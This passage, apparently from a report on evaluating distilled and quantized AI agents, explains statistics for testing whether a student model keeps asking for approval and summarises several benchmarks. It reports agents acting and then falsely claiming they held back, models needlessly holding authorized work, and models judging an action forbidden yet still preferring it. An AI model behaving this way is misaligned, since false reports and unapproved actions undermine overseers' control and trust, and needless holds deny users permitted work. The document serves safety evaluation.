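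## How to measure whether a safety behavior was kept

Suppose a developer distills a large agent into an 8-billion-parameter student, quantizes it to 4 bits, and wants to know whether it still asks for approval when it should. The test needs cases where the agent should ask and cases where it should go ahead. Each set needs its own score because a combined score can hide a large loss, as it did for Dhoka and colleagues' pruned Qwen model.

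### Which models to compare

The developer should test the teacher, the student before distillation, the distilled student at full precision and the final 4-bit student on the same cases. As a control, the developer should also test a copy of the original student fine-tuned on the same tasks without a teacher. Otherwise, the developer may blame distillation for damage that any fine-tuning would cause, as could have happened with Gemma in one of Budathoki and colleagues' tests.

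This control is harder to build when the training data are the teacher's own trajectories, because removing the teacher also removes the data. The developer could instead train the student on human completions of the same tasks or on its own successful runs. The developer could also use a teacher that lacks the unwanted behavior, as Dang and colleagues did in their controls.

### Testing the file that people will run

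A safety test should use the exact file that will go onto people's devices. The full-precision student is easier to test, but Kadadekar found 4-bit builds that kept their quality scores yet refused far less often than the originals.

Even rebuilding a model file in the same format can change the model's behavior. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) applied GPTQ and AWQ to four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, five times each, changing only the sample text that guides the rounding. In five of eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the sample text. The tests covered general knowledge and mathematics, but Kaya's experiments suggest that refusal also depends on the exact rounding errors.

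If someone will fine-tune the student again, for example on a company's own documents, the developer should repeat the test afterward. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested students with 1.7 billion parameters and found that attacks succeeded against all of them less than 3% of the time before further fine-tuning. Afterward, attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time against a student trained by on-policy distillation and 15.5% of the time against one trained on text it didn't write itself, though both had the same teacher. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly found that adding safety examples to the training data improved safety measured after later fine-tuning faster than safety measured before it.

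The test should also use the same software, chat format and scoring rules for every model. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, the model's score on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### The retention ratio

The simplest summary of what a student kept is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{final}}}{S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where each $S$ is the share of cases needing approval in which that model asks. Suppose the teacher asks in 190 of 200 such cases and the final student in 180. Then $R$ is 90% divided by 95%, or about 95%. That sounds like a small loss, although the number of missed questions has doubled from 10 to 20.

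The ratio can be high even when the teacher is unsafe. If the teacher asks for approval in only 40% of the cases and the student in 38%, retention is again 95%, but the student acts without approval in most cases where it should have asked. Retention exceeds 100% when the student asks more often than the teacher, which is no improvement if the student also asks more often before harmless actions.

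The retention ratio is unstable when its denominator, the number of cases where the teacher shows the behavior, is small. If the teacher asks in 4 cases and the student in 2, retention is 50%, but it would be 75% if the student asked in just one more. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) leaves out a relative measure of variation because dividing by rates near zero makes small differences look large.

This problem gets worse if the developer subtracts the control's score to isolate what the teacher contributed, as in Plaut's persistence formula:

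$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{S_{\text{final}} - S_{\text{control}}}{S_{\text{teacher}} - S_{\text{control}}}$$

If the teacher is at 95% and the student is at 90%, corrected retention is 50% with a control at 85% and −150% with a control at 93%. The student's behavior is the same in both cases, so any ratio needs the raw counts beside it.

### Comparing the same cases

The totals of 190 and 180 don't reveal whether the two models asked in the same cases. Suppose they break down like this:

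| | Student asks | Student acts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher asks | 176 | 14 |
| Teacher acts | 4 | 6 |

The student lost 14 of the teacher's questions and gained 4 that the teacher missed. The 182 cases in which both models did the same thing carry no information about which one asks more. If the student were equally likely to lose or gain a question, each of the other 18 cases would be like a coin flip. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is

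$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{18}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18} \approx 0.03$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains why it is better than a test of the difference between two proportions when both models are tested on the same cases. A standard test that assumes the models faced different cases would give a $p$ of about 0.06 here.

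The same totals would be much weaker evidence if the student had lost 20 questions and gained 10. The net loss would still be 10, but $p$ would be about 0.10.

A compressed model can score almost the same as its original even when many of its individual answers have changed. Dutta and colleagues showed this for individual compressed models, and Singh found it across 1,707 published comparisons. The typical share of answers that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they answered different questions correctly.

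A small difference between two rates can also be more consistent than it looks. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared how often different kinds of pushback made a model change its answer. For one model, two kinds had success rates less than a percentage point apart. But on the questions where only one of the two worked, one kind succeeded more than three times as often as the other.

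After running the test, the developer should read the 14 lost cases. They would be more worrying if they all involved permanent deletions than if they were unrelated lapses. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can stay within a limit on average safety loss while getting worse on a substantial share of prompts.

### How many cases to test

Measuring rare failures takes far more than 200 cases. A student that fails to ask 1% of the time will still pass 300 independent cases in a row about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. So a clean result on 300 cases shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, $n$ cases without a failure show that the rate is below about $3/n$ at the same confidence level, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

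An agent that makes 50 decisions a day that need approval, and fails to ask for it 1% of the time, will act without permission about every other day.

The cases also have to differ from each other. Running 60 scenarios five times each gives 300 results, but the student may make the same mistake in all five runs of a scenario. Language models can write thousands of new scenarios, but some will be flawed. In *AgentAbstain*, a benchmark described below, three reviewers judged 94–98% of a sample of generated tasks to be well designed. When 2–6% of tasks may be flawed, measuring a failure rate of 0.1% requires checking the apparent failures by hand.

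### Setting a margin in advance

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the student kept the behavior. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the student fails 6 that the teacher passed and passes 2 that the teacher failed. McNemar's test gives a $p$ of 0.29, but the student's pass rate could plausibly be as much as 4.3 points below the teacher's. The developer should decide before testing how much loss is acceptable, and accept the student only if the data rule out a larger loss.

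The number of cases this takes depends on the margin $m$ and on the share of cases $d$ in which the two models differ:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

If the models differ in 9% of cases, as in the table above, the test needs about 220 cases for a margin of 5 points, about 1,400 for 2 points and about 5,600 for 1 point. With these numbers of cases, a student that is as good as its teacher has an 80% chance of passing. If the student is a little worse, the test needs more cases for the same chance.

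The formula comes from Singh, who presents it as the sample size for an equivalence test, which has to rule out a gain as well as a loss. That test needs a larger sample, because with this one an equally good model would pass only about 60% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 39% more cases. For a safety behavior, the developer mainly needs to rule out a loss, and the formula gives the correct sample size for that.

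Developers rarely set margins. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or the item-by-item results that others would need to check the claim.

### Repeating the training and the test

Testing one student isn't enough to show what a training method usually does, because results can vary widely between training seeds, as Dang's did. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model five times on the same data, and the harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, partly because the answers were sampled at random.

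Excessive caution may vary more across seeds than harmful compliance does. In *Safety for Whom?*, two seeds differed by up to 8 points in how often the model refused harmless prompts, but by at most 2.3 points in how often it gave unsafe answers. A developer who releases one student mostly needs to test that student thoroughly. Anyone claiming that a method preserves asking should report results for several students separately, because an average can hide a bad one.

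Each case needs several runs if the agent samples its output. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging a model on a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Running the teacher twice on the whole test also helps, because differences between the two runs show how much of the student's apparent loss could be chance.

### Whether the student responds to the right things

The calculations so far assume that the test properly measures asking. *DelegationBench*, by Shiva Pochampally, shows how a high score can mislead. It has 156 short invented scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

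The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs. The two versions in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone, or who will see the result. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the trash in one version and deleting it permanently in the other.

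Three computer science students labeled every scenario, and at least two agreed on the label for 149. Ten models judged each scenario five times. Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing them the proposed action.

| Model | Agreement with the annotators | Pairs where the rate of acting moved as intended | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when using tools |
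|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 56.3% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 62.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 64.6% | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 70.8% | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 56.3% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
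| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 64.6% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 56.3% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

To show that agreement with annotators alone proves little, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. The rule's output is to request information if the text contains one of 15 phrases about something missing, to ask permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and to act otherwise. It agreed with the annotators 69.1% of the time, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. A student model could likewise match its teacher's overall rate of asking by reacting to words like "delete".

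Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators most often, yet its rate of acting didn't change in any of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes. The annotators' answers hardly changed either. A majority of them would have acted in only 10% of the low-stakes versions and in none of the high-stakes ones. A model that asked every time would have matched them almost perfectly, so these pairs are a poor test of whether a model's behavior depends on the stakes.

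Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility differed in more than one way. Counting only the stakes pairs without this problem reduced the measured effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of acting from 42 points to 12, but increased the effect on Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 65 to 100.

Whether the user had requested the action had the clearest effect. When the user hadn't, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%.

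Presenting the same decisions in five equivalent ways also changed how often models acted, by up to 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. A student can therefore seem to have lost its teacher's caution when it is only more sensitive to format. Varying the order of the options takes almost no extra effort and brought every model at least slightly closer to the annotators' votes.

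#### From judging to acting

All ten models asked for permission less often when they used tools than when they judged a proposed action. The drop has no single clear cause because the two settings differ in several ways. With tools, the prompt didn't mention permission, and the model had to come up with the action itself. It could therefore choose a gentler action that needed no approval, though this probably doesn't explain most of the drop for Flash-Lite. On the 29 scenarios where Pochampally could check this fully, Flash-Lite called the proposed tool in 81% of runs. Across all models, two reviewers judged that 94–96% of such calls did what the proposed action would have done.

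Each model used the proposed tool more often in scenarios where it judged acting to be safer. But ranking the models by how readily they judged that they should act didn't predict which ones acted most readily with tools. A developer who compares teacher and student only on their judgments could therefore be wrong about which one asks more often in use.

When an agent asked, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then acted in 117 of the 120 cases where it had simply requested permission, but in only a third of those where it had asked about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer a question about timing.

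The models did well when the right answer was explicit. All ten asked for the missing fact in every trial of 12 scenarios that plainly lacked one. In a separate test, three models received written rules about when to ask and followed them with 97.3–100% accuracy, averaged across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The same three models made no mistakes at 17 decision points adapted from a retail benchmark. As with Dang's deletion habit, a test made up of clear rules could miss the damage.

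*DelegationBench* is too small to support firm conclusions by itself. The scenarios are synthetic, each feature has only 12 pairs, and the annotators often disagreed about whether the agent should act. The smallest model of known size has 20 billion parameters, and the paper does not compare any teacher with its student.

### Needless caution and belated caution

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 106 workplace decisions. Each model was given the evidence and asked whether to proceed or hold the action for review. Models wrongly held authorized work 28.1% of the time but wrongly allowed unsafe work only 1.0% of the time. Always holding would score 47.2% and always proceeding 52.8%, so a model can't score well by giving the same answer every time.

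Some scenarios come from public incidents, and others look similar but reverse the evidence. In one incident scenario, a benefits agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the notices. In the mirrored case, the agent is about to send a single notice, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the recipient's eligibility and due process. Only 6 of the 30 combinations allowed it. Overall, models were right on 98.5% of the incident scenarios and 63.8% of the mirrored cases.

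That gap depends heavily on who wrote the labels. With labels from three independent raters, it shrinks from about 35 points to 4. The tendency to hold too much work is more robust, since the raters' labels raise the rate of wrongly held work to 41.1%. An automatic keyword match had also added misleading risk flags to 17 scenarios, but the rate is still 19.4% without those.

The low rate of unsafe approvals is less certain for any one model. Eighteen of the 30 combinations made no unsafe approvals by majority vote over five trials, but each was tested on only 50 scenarios where it should have held. By the rule of three, zero failures in 50 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

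Model size predicted performance poorly. At low reasoning effort, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model wrongly held 23% of authorized actions, compared with 41% for the 120-billion-parameter version. Like most of *DelegationBench*, this benchmark tests judgments, not actions.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests actions directly, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a contradictory instruction or a failed tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

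The best of 17 large models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have and held back on 65.4% of the others, while Claude completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. A developer couldn't tell from the paired score alone which mistake to expect from each model.

Checking both tool calls and final messages revealed several kinds of failure. When agents should have held back, they did so and explained why in 59.9% of runs. They stopped without explaining why in 17.8% and went ahead in 19.7%. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back, so a test based only on the final message would count these runs as cautious. For example, some agents canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

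Liu and colleagues also report how often an agent held back in pairs where it completed the ordinary task. This measure is especially useful for small students, because a student that can't operate the tools will rarely do anything it shouldn't. By this measure, the median model failed to hold back in 41% of cases. Each model attempted each task only once. The benchmark also counts refusals and questions as the same response, so it can't measure how often a model asks for approval.

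### Judging correctly and still preferring the action

A model may correctly label an action as forbidden and still give it the highest probability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters in *Says Block, Still Acts*, using 60 cases in which an action was possible but broke a stated policy. They asked each model for a verdict, then separately measured which of several tool calls it ranked as most likely. Qwen3 32B gave the correct verdict but still ranked the forbidden call highest in 16 cases, Mistral Small in 35 and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. These rankings are based on probabilities, and the models didn't carry out the calls.

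When the models were choosing what to do, a probe trained on their internal activations during judgment could still distinguish allowed from forbidden actions, so the relevant information was still there. But changing the activations to push the verdict toward "block" barely changed the models' preference for the action. At the main strength tested, the effect was only 1–4% of that from targeting the choice of action directly.

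Writing "block" into the prompt strongly shifted the models' preferences. A developer might therefore make a student's verdict more effective by feeding it back as text or having the harness enforce it. Training a student to give the right verdict may not be enough, and testing its verdicts won't show whether it was.

### What to report

| Report | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Raw counts for the teacher, the original student, the control without a teacher, and the student before and after quantization | Blaming or crediting distillation for the effects of fine-tuning, size or quantization |
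| Missed questions and needless questions, separately | Rewarding a student that asks about everything |
| Retention, next to the raw counts | Overlooking an unsafe teacher or a tiny denominator |
| Questions lost and gained, with McNemar's test | Missing changes that cancel out in the totals |
| A margin set in advance, and the largest loss the data allow | Treating "no significant difference" as proof |
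| The number of independent cases, and an upper limit on rare failures | Reading zero failures as zero risk |
| Each training seed, with several runs per case | Mistaking a lucky student for a good method |
| Matched pairs and several question formats | Rewarding keywords or a familiar format |
| Tool calls as well as judgments and final messages | Counting cautious words as cautious actions |
| Item-by-item results | Claims that nobody else can check |
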